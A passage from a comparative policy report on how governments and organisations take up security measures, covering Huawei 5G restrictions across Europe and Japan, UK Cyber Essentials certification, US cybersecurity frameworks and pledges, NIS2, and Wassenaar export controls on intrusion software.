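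In July 2024 the government signed contracts with the three operators. The operators must remove critical Chinese components from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese technology in critical functions of the network management systems by the end of 2029. Rühlig considers the core deadline purely symbolic, because only Telefónica still had Chinese equipment in its core and it already planned to remove it. The 2029 deadline affects software and requires no new antennas. The contracts are usually interpreted as also letting operators keep the Chinese software that runs their base stations, but outsiders can't confirm this because the contracts are secret.

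Rühlig expects Chinese suppliers' share of German radio equipment to stay at around 60 percent until at least 2028. Cullen International nevertheless classed Germany as having an explicit ban in 2024. Krolikowski and Hall had predicted that Germany's gradual tightening of restrictions would greatly reduce Huawei's role over the decade, but there was little sign of that reduction by 2025. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is restricting a supplier gradually or putting off the decision.

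The contracts may even have made further restrictions more expensive, because operators can cite the contracts when claiming compensation. Political pressure still kept growing. In June 2026, a fault in the railway's radio system stopped German trains, and security politicians called for a ban on Chinese components in critical infrastructure, according to dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026).

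In November 2026 German media reported that the network regulator planned to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. The interior ministry could then prohibit Chinese equipment in the largest part of the network, which the 2024 contracts had mostly not affected. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which relays reports by Handelsblatt and Golem, says that all the operators consider the plan disproportionate, that the regulator had given no date for the final rules, and that the deadline for operators to comply was undecided. Replacing the equipment could take extensive work, because Huawei and ZTE sell integrated systems whose parts don't always work with other manufacturers' equipment (Semlali, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux*, 2026).

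### An early ban in Sweden and a cautious approach in Spain

Sweden banned Chinese equipment from critical parts of its 5G networks in October 2020, when its telecoms regulator approved four companies to bid for 5G frequencies. Operators knew the rule before they bought the frequencies. Krolikowski and Hall argue that auctioning frequencies gave Germany and the UK less influence over operators than Japan had. Sweden's case shows that a government can attach security conditions to an auction.

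Sweden's 5G ban was explicit and cited national security. Rühlig lists Sweden among the countries on which China has imposed formal or informal trade restrictions, but doesn't say that the ban was the reason. The Netherlands is also on the list, though it had no ban like Sweden's.

Spain has given more weight to its economic ties with China. A Spanish telecoms regulator told Rühlig in February 2025 that Spain was not the country most exposed to China, but that "we need China for our development". El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026) reports that Spain decided in October 2026 to keep Huawei in its mobile networks. The newspaper calls Spain and Germany the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers. This may be true by amount of equipment, but Chinese firms had a larger share of the 5G network in Austria, Bulgaria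 and Hungary.

Hungary has welcomed Huawei more openly. Its government argued that the company's technology would make the economy more competitive and said there was no evidence for the security concerns.

### The cases compared

The table uses the best documented figure for each country, so the shares are not all directly comparable.

| Country | Chinese equipment | Who shaped the decision | Result |
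|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | In one major carrier's 4G base stations | Prime minister's office | Unannounced exclusion, December 2018 |
| Sweden | None in 5G | Government and telecoms regulator | Explicit ban, October 2020 |
| France | Partnerships with all four main operators | President and prime minister | Authorisation law, 2019; phase-out by 2028 |
| UK | Above 40% of 5G radio equipment | Government, under pressure from MPs | Full ban, July 2020; removal by 2027 |
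| Italy | Above 50% of 5G radio equipment | Operators, then the government | Case-by-case vetoes |
| Netherlands | Huawei antennas at KPN | Task force and operators | Choice left to operators in 2019 |
| Germany | 50–65% of each main operator's 4G equipment | Four ministries or offices, each with a veto | Limited contracts, 2024; wider rules planned |
| Spain | Below 40% of 5G radio equipment | Government | Huawei remains |

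#### Installed base

Restrictions cost least where governments acted before operators built their 5G networks, as Japan and Sweden did. Rühlig notes that several other EU states cut the Chinese share sharply during the 5G rollout, when operators had to replace equipment anyway. Germany waited, and its operators kept installing Chinese equipment. The installed base therefore contributed to the government's indecision but also partly resulted from it.

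A large installed base did not always prevent a ban. The UK imposed one despite its large base, but gave operators seven years to remove the equipment. In Austria, the operator Drei estimates that a mandatory replacement would cost several hundred million euros. Drei and its rival Magenta both ask for "realistic transition periods" in Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). Magenta also cites an estimate from the operators' trade association, whose members would pay for the replacement, that it could cost up to €40 billion across Europe, at least three times the Commission's figure.

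#### Domestic suppliers

Domestic supplier interests do not fully explain which countries banned Huawei. Sweden is home to Ericsson, which stood to gain from Huawei's exclusion, but Finland has Nokia and had no explicit ban in 2024. Estonia and Romania had bans without a major supplier to protect. Krolikowski and Hall chose three countries where no domestic firm could supply a full 5G network at the time of the debate, and those countries' policies still differed greatly.

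A supplier's home government might also have promoted restrictions at EU level. *Cybersecurity in the European Union* (Freiin von Blomberg, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, traced how the EU came to treat Chinese suppliers as a security problem and concluded that American influence mattered more than Swedish and Finnish influence. This is limited evidence, but it fits the national cases. A domestic supplier may make a ban easier to accept without being necessary for one.

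#### Exposure to retaliation

Fear of China seems to have affected how governments acted more consistently than whether they acted. Japan, which had already faced Chinese consumer boycotts and apparent limits on rare-earth exports, excluded Huawei early without saying so publicly. France avoided naming Huawei in its law. In Germany, the same fear helped delay and weaken the restrictions.

This may be one reason Christie and colleagues found only a weak relation with trade. Their scores measure how far a government restricted Huawei, not whether trade made it more discreet about doing so. National trade shares can also hide a single industry's dependence on China, such as that of German carmakers. Germany also counts against their suggestion that large economies restrict Huawei because they can withstand Chinese pressure. It has the EU's largest economy, but fear of Chinese pressure still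 held it back.

#### Government structure

A strong executive helped France and Japan act quickly, but it did not determine which side the government took. In Britain and Germany, parliament wanted tougher rules than the head of government did. Sweden had a minority coalition in 2020 and still imposed one of the earliest explicit bans in the EU.

How each country designed its legal powers may have mattered more. In France, operators need government permission to use equipment, and it lasts only three to eight years, so an operator that buys from Huawei risks losing the right to use what it bought. Italian law creates so much extra paperwork for non-European equipment that Rühlig thinks choosing Huawei is increasingly uneconomic. In Germany, the government had to act, because Huawei could stay unless four ministries or offices agreed to exclude it. All three countries would count as having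 adopted a law on high-risk suppliers, but delay favoured Huawei only in Germany.

#### Regulatory capacity

The capacity theory predicts more uptake where governments have more expertise. Britain and Germany had some of Europe's most experienced technical agencies, which initially advised that they could manage the risk without a full ban. The German agency opened a joint laboratory with Huawei in 2018 and later tested the company's components, reportedly without finding backdoors. Japan restricted Huawei without a comparable public inspection programme.

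Expertise therefore gave governments an alternative to a ban. It also produced evidence that could support a ban, and British MPs cited the board's critical reports for that purpose in 2020. In Germany, the main obstacle was political disagreement, which more inspectors would not have resolved.

#### Alliance pressure

Japan and the UK fit the statistical pattern well. Both depended on American intelligence and military cooperation, and both excluded Huawei. Sweden fits less well, because it joined NATO only in 2024, more than three years after its ban. The Dutch government resisted direct requests from the US secretary of state and ambassador in 2019. Germany hosts many American troops, yet Rühlig concludes that US pressure was not decisive there. The US ambassador had threatened to stop sharing intelligence, but the US did not carry out the threat.

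Pressure seems to have worked best when the US could directly change an ally's options. Its chip restrictions made Huawei's future equipment harder for Britain to trust and gave Johnson a reason for the ban that he could present as technical. None of the statistical study's measures could detect this kind of influence.

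## Surveys and programme evaluations: voluntary cybersecurity baselines

The 5G studies compare at most a few dozen governments, but researchers studying cybersecurity baselines can draw on the decisions of thousands of organisations. The best figures come from the UK, where officials can count the certificates issued under the baseline. Large companies there are far more likely than small ones to hold a certificate, and many firms get one to satisfy customers or government buyers. The evidence that certificates prevent attacks is weaker than the government has suggested.

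### How Cyber Essentials works

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks, including those by people with little technical skill. The scheme doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the scheme's five controls. An organisation has to block unnecessary internet traffic with firewalls, configure its devices securely, limit what each user can access, stop malicious software from running, and install security updates.

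For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation's board signs off its answers to an online questionnaire, and one of more than 340 licensed firms reviews them. For the higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates expire after a year.

The basic certification fee is £320 plus tax for an organisation with up to nine users and £440 for one with 10 to 49, according to Forensic Control (2026), a certifying firm. The firm itself charged £1,350 and £1,600 for the Plus audit in July 2026. These prices don't include staff time or any new equipment.

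### Uptake by company size

The table's figures on awareness and policies come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses in late 2025. The certificate rates come from *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) by CyberSmart, a security vendor, which divided official certificate counts by the number of UK businesses with employees.

| Employees | Had heard of Cyber Essentials | Had a formal security policy | Certificates per 100 businesses, year to June 2024 | Certificates per 100 businesses, year to June 2026 |
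|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 14% | 31% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10–49 | 25% | 52% | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 50–249 | 56% | 75% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 250 or more | 64% | 89% | 40.4 | 51.6 |

Over the two years, the rate grew by about 45 percent among the smallest firms and 28 percent among the largest. The relative gap narrowed slightly, but the absolute gap widened from 39 to 50 percentage points.

The rate for large businesses is probably too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and the official counts appear to include public bodies and charities, which CyberSmart's business totals leave out. In DSIT's survey, only 35 percent of large businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 21 percent a year earlier, but that figure is also uncertain because only 155 large businesses took part. For firms with 10 to 49 employees, the survey figure is the higher of the two, at 12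 percent, perhaps because some follow the scheme without holding a current certificate. Among businesses of all sizes, 18 percent didn't know whether they held this or a similar accreditation, although the researchers had asked for the person most responsible for security.

Many more firms have the controls than the certificate. In the same survey, 24 percent of all businesses and 70 percent of large ones reported controls in all five areas. The overall share was down from 29 percent in 2020/2021. The number of certificates, however, has more than doubled since April 2020, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The scheme grew quickly without any visible rise in basic security across British business, which is understandable when it reaches only about 3 percent of employers.

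### Why small firms stay out

Most small firms haven't heard of the scheme, so few have considered it. Only 3 percent of the smallest businesses had someone in an IT role looking after security. The owner or chief executive did this more often, and one owner told DSIT's interviewers about asking their grandchildren for advice. This fits the theory that parties fail to comply because they lack staff and knowledge.

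But a small firm may also have little to gain. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Even at the 95th percentile, micro and small businesses reported a cost of only £4,000. In the decision rule, the firm's own security benefit *b* is usually small, and an annual fee plus several days' work may exceed it. DSIT warns that surveys of this size measure rare, very expensive incidents poorly, so the true average benefit could be much higher than owners think.

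Awareness of government guidance helps, but many businesses that see it don't act on it. Among businesses that recalled seeing any, 38 percent said they had changed something in response and 46 percent had done nothing. The gap between sizes was fairly modest here, with 49 percent of medium-sized businesses making a change and 36 percent of the smallest. A change could be as simple as new antivirus software, while a certificate requires all five controls at once.

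Firms also find some controls harder than others. In the survey, 81 percent of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, which they can buy as a product, but only 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Updates take continuing work and can be impossible on old equipment. A large manufacturer explained that its machines "rely on old software" that would not meet the standard. Like a mobile operator with many Huawei antennas already installed, it would have to replace working equipment to comply.

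### Government contracts and customers

Since 2014, the UK government has required Cyber Essentials certification for some central government contracts, mostly those involving personal information or certain IT products and services. The scheme issued about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and more than 3,500 in February 2024. DSIT attributes this growth mainly to the contract rule. In its evaluation, 35 percent of current and former certificate holders named government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, the most common answer.

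The application records suggest that other customers now matter more. In the year to June 2026, according to CyberSmart's tables, 11 percent of applicants cited a government contract, 12 percent cited a commercial contract, 30 percent wanted to improve their security generally, and 40 percent wanted to give their customers confidence. Applicants who wanted to give their customers confidence account for about 61 percent of the growth in annual certificates since the year to June 2024, and those who cited a government contract account for 7 percent.

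The two sources are compatible because the evaluation's questions were about the first certificate, while the records include every renewal. A firm may join the scheme because of a government contract and later stay for other reasons. About 85 to 90 percent of certificates seem to be renewed, although the data doesn't follow individual firms. It is also hard to say how many of the firms seeking customer confidence joined voluntarily. CyberSmart counts them as voluntary, but a small technology firm told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it".

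The share of large companies that required Cyber Essentials from their suppliers rose from 10 to 26 percent in a year, according to DSIT, though among businesses of all sizes it was only 3 percent. The Ministry of Defence has gone further by asking all its industry partners to reach the first level of its own certification scheme by 31 December 2026. That level includes Cyber Essentials for the relevant business-critical systems, according to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026).

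The government is also trying to reach small suppliers through a second voluntary framework, the Cyber Resilience Pledge. About 60 firms had signed at its launch, including Deloitte and Vodafone, according to ITPro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*. Under the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack*, a signer checks which of its suppliers hold the certificate and presents the results to its board, which may exempt suppliers if it gets adequate assurance another way. Signers also publish a yearly update and explain to DSIT any action they can't carry out, according to *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the declaration by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The pledge gives companies considerable discretion, but it may feel compulsory to a supplier that could lose a large customer.

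Insurance has had less influence on uptake so far. One charity said cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without a certificate, and another was considering the Plus version mainly because insurers had begun to ask for it. But only about 2 percent of applicants cited an insurer's requirement in the year to June 2026, the same share as two years earlier. Insurers can put little pressure on the many firms that have no cover. In the 2025/2026 survey, 47 percent of businesses had some cyber insurance, and 10 percent had a dedicated policy.

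### Do certificates prevent attacks?

The controls seem to work when organisations use them. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The five controls mitigated 99 percent of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the same group found 137 vulnerabilities. The controls fully mitigated 69 percent and partly mitigated another 29 percent. Neither study can show whether the certificate leads firms to adopt controls they would otherwise lack.

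The government hired Pye Tait, a research consultancy, to answer that question. In late 2023 the firm surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had, then interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. Of the holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls had improved their protection. The firm also asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have put each control in place without getting certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2.

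Taken literally, those answers mean the scheme changed little. Pye Tait points out that people may overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and one interview supports this. Staff at a large company said Cyber Essentials had drawn their attention to 500 to 600 machines near the end of support that nobody would otherwise have been watching. The company might well have given itself a high score for installing updates before it found those machines.

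Uncertified organisations in the comparison group reported about as much understanding of cybersecurity, and confidence in handling it, as certified ones. Pye Tait attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified, which is plausible, but the same result would appear if certification made little difference.

The samples were also weak. The certifying firms and the scheme's operator emailed the survey to certificate holders, and nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, researchers phoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses. They did not match the two groups in detail on characteristics other than certification. Surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later would have been more informative, but the researchers chose a quicker design.

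The most impressive figure is for insurance claims. Among organisations with the same insurance policy, those with Cyber Essentials made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022, according to the NCSC's annual review. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech from October 2024, puts the reduction at 92 percent and says, of whether the scheme improves security, that "we can now prove that it does".

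Insurance claims are in one respect better evidence than firms' own reports of attacks, because a firm that wants money from its insurer has a reason to report an attack. In an earlier survey, 50 percent of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24 percent of uncertified ones. The certified organisations may have noticed more attacks, so comparing reported attacks could make a useful scheme look harmful.

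But the comparison of claims has the same selection problem as the evidence on the IMF treaty, because the firms that joined may have been safer already. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year while careless firms have a 10 percent chance. If 95 percent of certified firms are careful, 1.45 percent of certified firms will claim. If only 30 percent of uncertified firms are careful, 7.3 percent of uncertified firms will claim. Certified firms would then be 80 percent less likely to claim.

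These numbers are invented, and only a very large difference between the groups would produce the whole gap. The controls block most common weaknesses, so they probably account for some of the reduction in claims, but the government's figures can't show how much of it comes from certification. Insurers could investigate this by comparing how firms' claims changed after they certified with how claims changed at similar uncertified firms over the same period.

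### The American framework that agencies couldn't count

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, four months before Cyber Essentials began. The framework is much broader than the British scheme. The 2018 version organised security work under five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divided these into 108 specific outcomes. NIST added a sixth function, "govern", in 2024. Organisations choose which outcomes to pursue and how far, and there is no pass mark, so two companies can both say they use the framework while doing very different things.

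People had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but a download doesn't show that anyone used it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly asked the agencies responsible for 16 critical sectors, such as energy and health care, how widely their sectors use it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that none of the nine lead agencies had measured this. By 2020, two of the nine had a method for measuring it, according to GAO. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined adoption in three of the 16 sectors, had taken initial steps in four, and had done nothing in nine.

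Even the three successes measured different things.

- The Defense Department found that about 95 percent of the relevant contracts contained a clause requiring NIST security rules. That shows adoption on paper, and the department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that officials did not consistently track whether contractors followed the rules.
- The Environmental Protection Agency counted 146 adopters among 264 eligible water utilities. But 146 is also the number of utilities that asked for and received its free assessment, so the count may partly measure interest in the assessment.
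- For government facilities, officials relied on reports that federal agencies had to submit about their own security.

Energy officials polled 145 experts at 77 companies, and 71 percent said they had implemented the framework, alone or with a related tool. GAO did not accept this as a measure of the whole sector. A later survey found that responding hospitals had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework, but hospitals with weak security may have been less willing to answer.

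Officials had some good reasons for the gaps. The Treasury, which is responsible for financial services, said it had no authority to make companies share the data, and in February 2025 it still had no date for finishing the work. The Department of Agriculture did ask companies in its sector about adoption, but concluded in January 2025 that it was "unknown", partly because companies were unwilling to share the information. A voluntary framework without a reporting duty can therefore leave a government unable to tell whether it has worked for more than a decade. Britain avoided much of this problem by including a certificate in its scheme from the start.

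#### Required use by federal agencies

The framework is voluntary for private companies, but a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. By May 2018, about a year later, officials rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

The order evidently didn't produce good security within a year. It is not clear whether agencies did better or worse than companies, because nobody gave companies a comparable rating. The figure exists because the order required agencies to report. Agencies also face little of the commercial pressure that British suppliers do, since an agency with poor security doesn't lose its customers to another agency.

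### The Secure by Design pledge

Cyber Essentials and the NIST framework are mainly for organisations that use software. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) turned to the companies that make it, with a voluntary pledge called Secure by Design. Each signer promised to work towards seven goals within a year:

1. increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in
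2. reduce default passwords
3. reduce one or more whole classes of software flaw
4. get more customers to install security updates
5. publish a policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them
6. publish accurate and timely records of known flaws
7. make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in

The fifth goal is easy to check because the policy either exists or it doesn't. Most of the others required "measurable" progress without saying how much. A company could claim success whether it raised the share of its customers using multi-factor authentication from 10 to 12 percent or from 10 to 90 percent. Signers chose how to demonstrate their progress, and the pledge included no outside audit. Their progress statements are therefore difficult to compare or combine into a rate of implementation.

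About 300 firms had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). That month Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who led the work, left the agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both took the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer and that the campaign's future was in doubt. Companies had also been urging CISA to scale the campaign back, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025).

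Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports that CISA had shrunk considerably by January 2026, and that a House spending bill included $20 million for it to fill "critical vacancies". CISA also withdrew from that year's RSA security conference, the event where it had launched the pledge. The signers' public promises still stand, but CISA staff are now much less likely to ask about them. Cyber Essentials depends less on particular officials, because buyers ask for the certificate and certifying firms earn money from renewals.

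### When baselines became law

The EU has made its baseline compulsory. The NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and food to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. In November 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not reporting that they had done so in full, and in May 2025 it sent a further warning to 19.

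Domestic politics caused some of the delay, and neither Germany nor Poland seems to have simply refused to comply. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 while its bill was still in parliament, and the law took effect only in December 2025. Poland's law, which also contains contested rules on high-risk suppliers, came into force in April 2026.

For a time, the directive mostly replaced differences between companies with differences between countries. Belgium met the deadline, so a medium-sized food producer there had legal duties about 14 months before a similar firm in Germany. This gap should shrink as the remaining states pass their laws, just as nearly all eventually did for the EU's telecoms code. But a count of laws measures only adoption. Whether a food producer then installs its updates will depend on national inspectors, and inspections may vary between countries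 as much as the timing did.

The United States has introduced binding rules sector by sector, often after an attack. Criminals disrupted the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, and within three months the government had issued two security directives for critical pipelines. It issued rules for freight and passenger railways that December. Some companies must now follow several sets of rules, and the financial markets regulator's requirements may duplicate or conflict with those for their sector. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had made limited progress in reconciling the rules.

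A law can also leave out the organisations with the lowest voluntary uptake. NIS2 generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff, for whom the paperwork would be most burdensome. In Britain, firms of that size make up almost 97 percent of employers, and fewer than 3 in 100 hold a Cyber Essentials certificate.

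## Regime histories and compliance studies: export-control coordination

Export controls depend more on what others do than cybersecurity baselines, which mostly ask organisations to protect themselves. A government that blocks a sensitive sale achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from another country, so governments have tried since the early Cold War to restrict the same goods at the same time. They have not always acted promptly after agreeing on a control. The EU wrote one Wassenaar control from 2013 into law within about 13 months, while the United States took more than eight years. Since 2022 Russia has also blocked important additions to the Wassenaar control lists, and smaller groups of states have coordinated controls without it.

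### From a proposal to a licence

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, a group of 17 Western-aligned states that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members could veto one another's sales as well as changes to the control lists. CoCom closed in March 1994, and its members kept using its lists until Wassenaar was ready. Russia, the Soviet Union's main successor, then joined Wassenaar as a founding member and gained a say over what the group controls.

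A member government proposes a new Wassenaar control, experts from the member states discuss the wording, and the December plenary adopts the entry if no member objects. This consensus rule lets one government stop a new entry, although NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes the lists as no longer subject to a veto. The members did give up the power to stop one another's exports.

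| Step | Who acts | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any member government | None |
| Common list | All 42 members, by consensus | Political |
| National law | Each government, or the European Commission for EU states | Political for most members, but EU law binds EU states |
| Licensing | National officials | Exporters have a legal duty to apply; officials decide each case at their own discretion |
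| Reports on sales and refusals | Each government | Political |

The EU handles the third step centrally. The European Commission updates a single list to match the commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes, and the list applies directly in every EU country, including Cyprus, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar. This saves small states much of the technical work of drafting a list, though their own officials still decide on licences and may treat similar exports differently.

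Members don't all view the common list the same way. A footnote in the 2014 version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text records that Russia and Ukraine see it as a "reference list" to help them select goods. France had the same reservation until 2009.

Wassenaar also screens applicants. Existing members consider whether a state already uses the common lists as a reference and has fully effective export controls, and they must all agree to admit it. Members may therefore have good controls partly because the group admits states that already have them. Von Stein found a similar selection effect with the IMF treaty.

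### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added two kinds of surveillance product to the dual-use list. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a network. The other was related to "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or change how its programs run. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) gives its popular names as "state trojans" and "spyware". The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

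The EU acted first. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014) replaced the whole EU list on 22 October 2014, and the new list took effect on 31 December, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The intrusion-software entries were a small part of the update, which made 400 changes, as King's College London's *EU commission updates EU control list on dual-use items* (2014) reports.

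In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, published only a draft rule in May 2015. BIS asked for public comments because it didn't know how the rule would affect companies, although the law did not require consultation on a foreign-affairs matter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export covered items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exemptions. It would have covered unpublished research on how to exploit computer flaws, as well as penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weaknesses by breaking into a client's systems with permission. BIS could ask applicants for source code, and it planned to refuse most licences for products that support "zero-day" exploits, which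 use flaws that the maker of the targeted product doesn't yet know about.

Security researchers often send details of such flaws to colleagues and software makers in other countries so that someone can fix them. Under the draft, they might have had to wait for a licence while attackers were already using the flaw. BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries described the wrong products, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which contains the final text and BIS's account of the delay. Congress called officials to testify and pressed the administration to renegotiate, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware US finally enacts intrusion software rule*.

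BIS could have narrowed its own draft, but much of the problem was in the text Wassenaar members had agreed on, so US officials took it back to the other members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the members limited the entries more clearly to tools that command and control intrusion software. They also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

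BIS published its rule in October 2021, with a new exception that allows most exports without a licence. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission. BIS then moved the rule's start date from 19 January to 7 March 2022, according to International Trade Insights (2022).

The researchers' objections explain the delay up to December 2017 well, but they explain the next four years less well because the new text had already met their main demands. Slow decision-making inside the US government probably caused some of the later delay. The Commission had moved faster partly because its task was to bring the EU list into line with existing commitments, which left it little room to rewrite an entry.

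An observer who counted laws in 2016 would have classed the EU as compliant and the United States as behind. The United States had plenty of lawyers, engineers and licensing officers, so lack of capacity doesn't explain its delay. An unclear rule, Chayes and Chayes's other main explanation, fits much better. The delay also led to a better text for every member, including those that had adopted the first version. It harmed security less than its length suggests, because BIS believed that US encryption rules already covered most of the products, though many of those could be exported under exceptions.

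### Which states build export controls

Wassenaar's members are mostly rich states with established export controls, so studying them reveals little about why other countries lack such controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, allows a wider comparison because it requires every state to have laws, including export controls, that help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Unlike Wassenaar's lists, the resolution is legally binding, but it sets no penalty for states that fall short, and compliance has been uneven.

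*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) compared the export-control systems of about 30 countries to test whether the differences followed from governments' interests or from their capacity to write and administer controls. The results gave more support to the capacity explanation.

Shortages of customs officers, licensing staff and technical experts can explain why states implement the resolution differently, whereas its legal status can't, because it binds every state equally. A state may therefore fail to carry out a binding rule for the same practical reasons that it fails to carry out a voluntary one. Willingness can still matter, because a government that sees little threat can ignore a duty that carries no penalty. Countries with capable governments also tend to be richer, export more advanced goods and have closer ties to other supplier states, and a sample of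 about 30 is too small to separate these influences reliably.

In the master's thesis *Explaining Regime Formation*, Heim (2003) tested whether states coordinate export controls through Wassenaar because they identify with a community of liberal states. Regression results generally supported this explanation for developed countries but not for developing ones. The same explanation may not work for both groups, and a study that pools them could hide the difference.

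Malaysia is a useful case because export controls offered it little security benefit and could potentially have hurt its trade a great deal. In 2004 it emerged that a nuclear smuggling network had made parts for Libya's weapons programme near Kuala Lumpur. Resolution 1540 followed within months, but Malaysia adopted comprehensive export controls only in 2010. Interviews with officials and civil society suggest that the main reasons were political and economic rewards from abroad, especially from the United States, and a change in the country's leadership. These seem to explain the timing of the law better than capacity does, though capacity may still affect how well Malaysia enforces it.

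Governments elsewhere have also worried about trade losses. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth 2010) examines the claim that controls on dual-use goods slow economic growth. The US State Department, which encourages other countries to adopt controls, commissioned the study. Even if controls have no visible effect on a whole economy, a single exporter can lose a large share of its sales, and the government may listen to that exporter.

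### Restricting while others sell

The decision rule set out earlier treated a party's security benefit as fixed. With export controls, the benefit depends on how easily the buyer can find another supplier. Suppose a government values keeping a product from a buyer at V, and blocking the sale costs its exporters L. Other suppliers then replace a share r of the blocked goods. Leaving aside outside rewards and penalties, the government gains from blocking the sale when

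**(1 − r) · V ≥ L**

Suppose, for illustration, that withholding a product has a full benefit (V) of 10 and a cost (L) of 4. If no other country makes the product, the share that rivals replace (r) is 0, and the benefit of 10 exceeds the cost. If rivals replace half of the goods, the benefit falls to 5, still slightly more than the cost. If they replace 80 percent, it falls to 2, and the government does better to keep selling. Its view of the danger might be the same in all three cases. AI companies may face a similar problem if they hold back a model while competitors release theirs.

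An agreement among suppliers can solve this by lowering r, but each supplier then has a reason to let the others restrict sales while it takes their customers. Wassenaar doesn't remove that incentive, although its reporting rule for the most sensitive goods at least lets a government learn when a partner has undercut it.

An export-control agreement needs only the few countries that could supply substitutes for the restricted goods, not all 42 Wassenaar members. That group can change, because a blocked buyer has a strong reason to develop its own products or pay someone else to do it. An agreement that works in its first year may therefore have little effect in its tenth, even if every party keeps its promise.

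The United States has probably found it harder over time to restrict technology on its own. Its share of the world's research and development spending fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2020). US spending stayed at around 3 percent of GDP, while other countries, especially China, greatly increased theirs. The US share is only a rough guide to r, because the US still dominates some products and has capable rivals in others.

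### Quantum computers and the Russian veto

Wassenaar's consensus rule became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since used its veto to block updates, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden responded by adopting national controls on some emerging technologies. Their lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so the EU's single market had several sets of rules for the same kinds of product.

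Despite the veto, Wassenaar members updated control entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes at their December 2025 plenary. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). These changes are useful but modest compared with controls on quantum computers or the latest chips.

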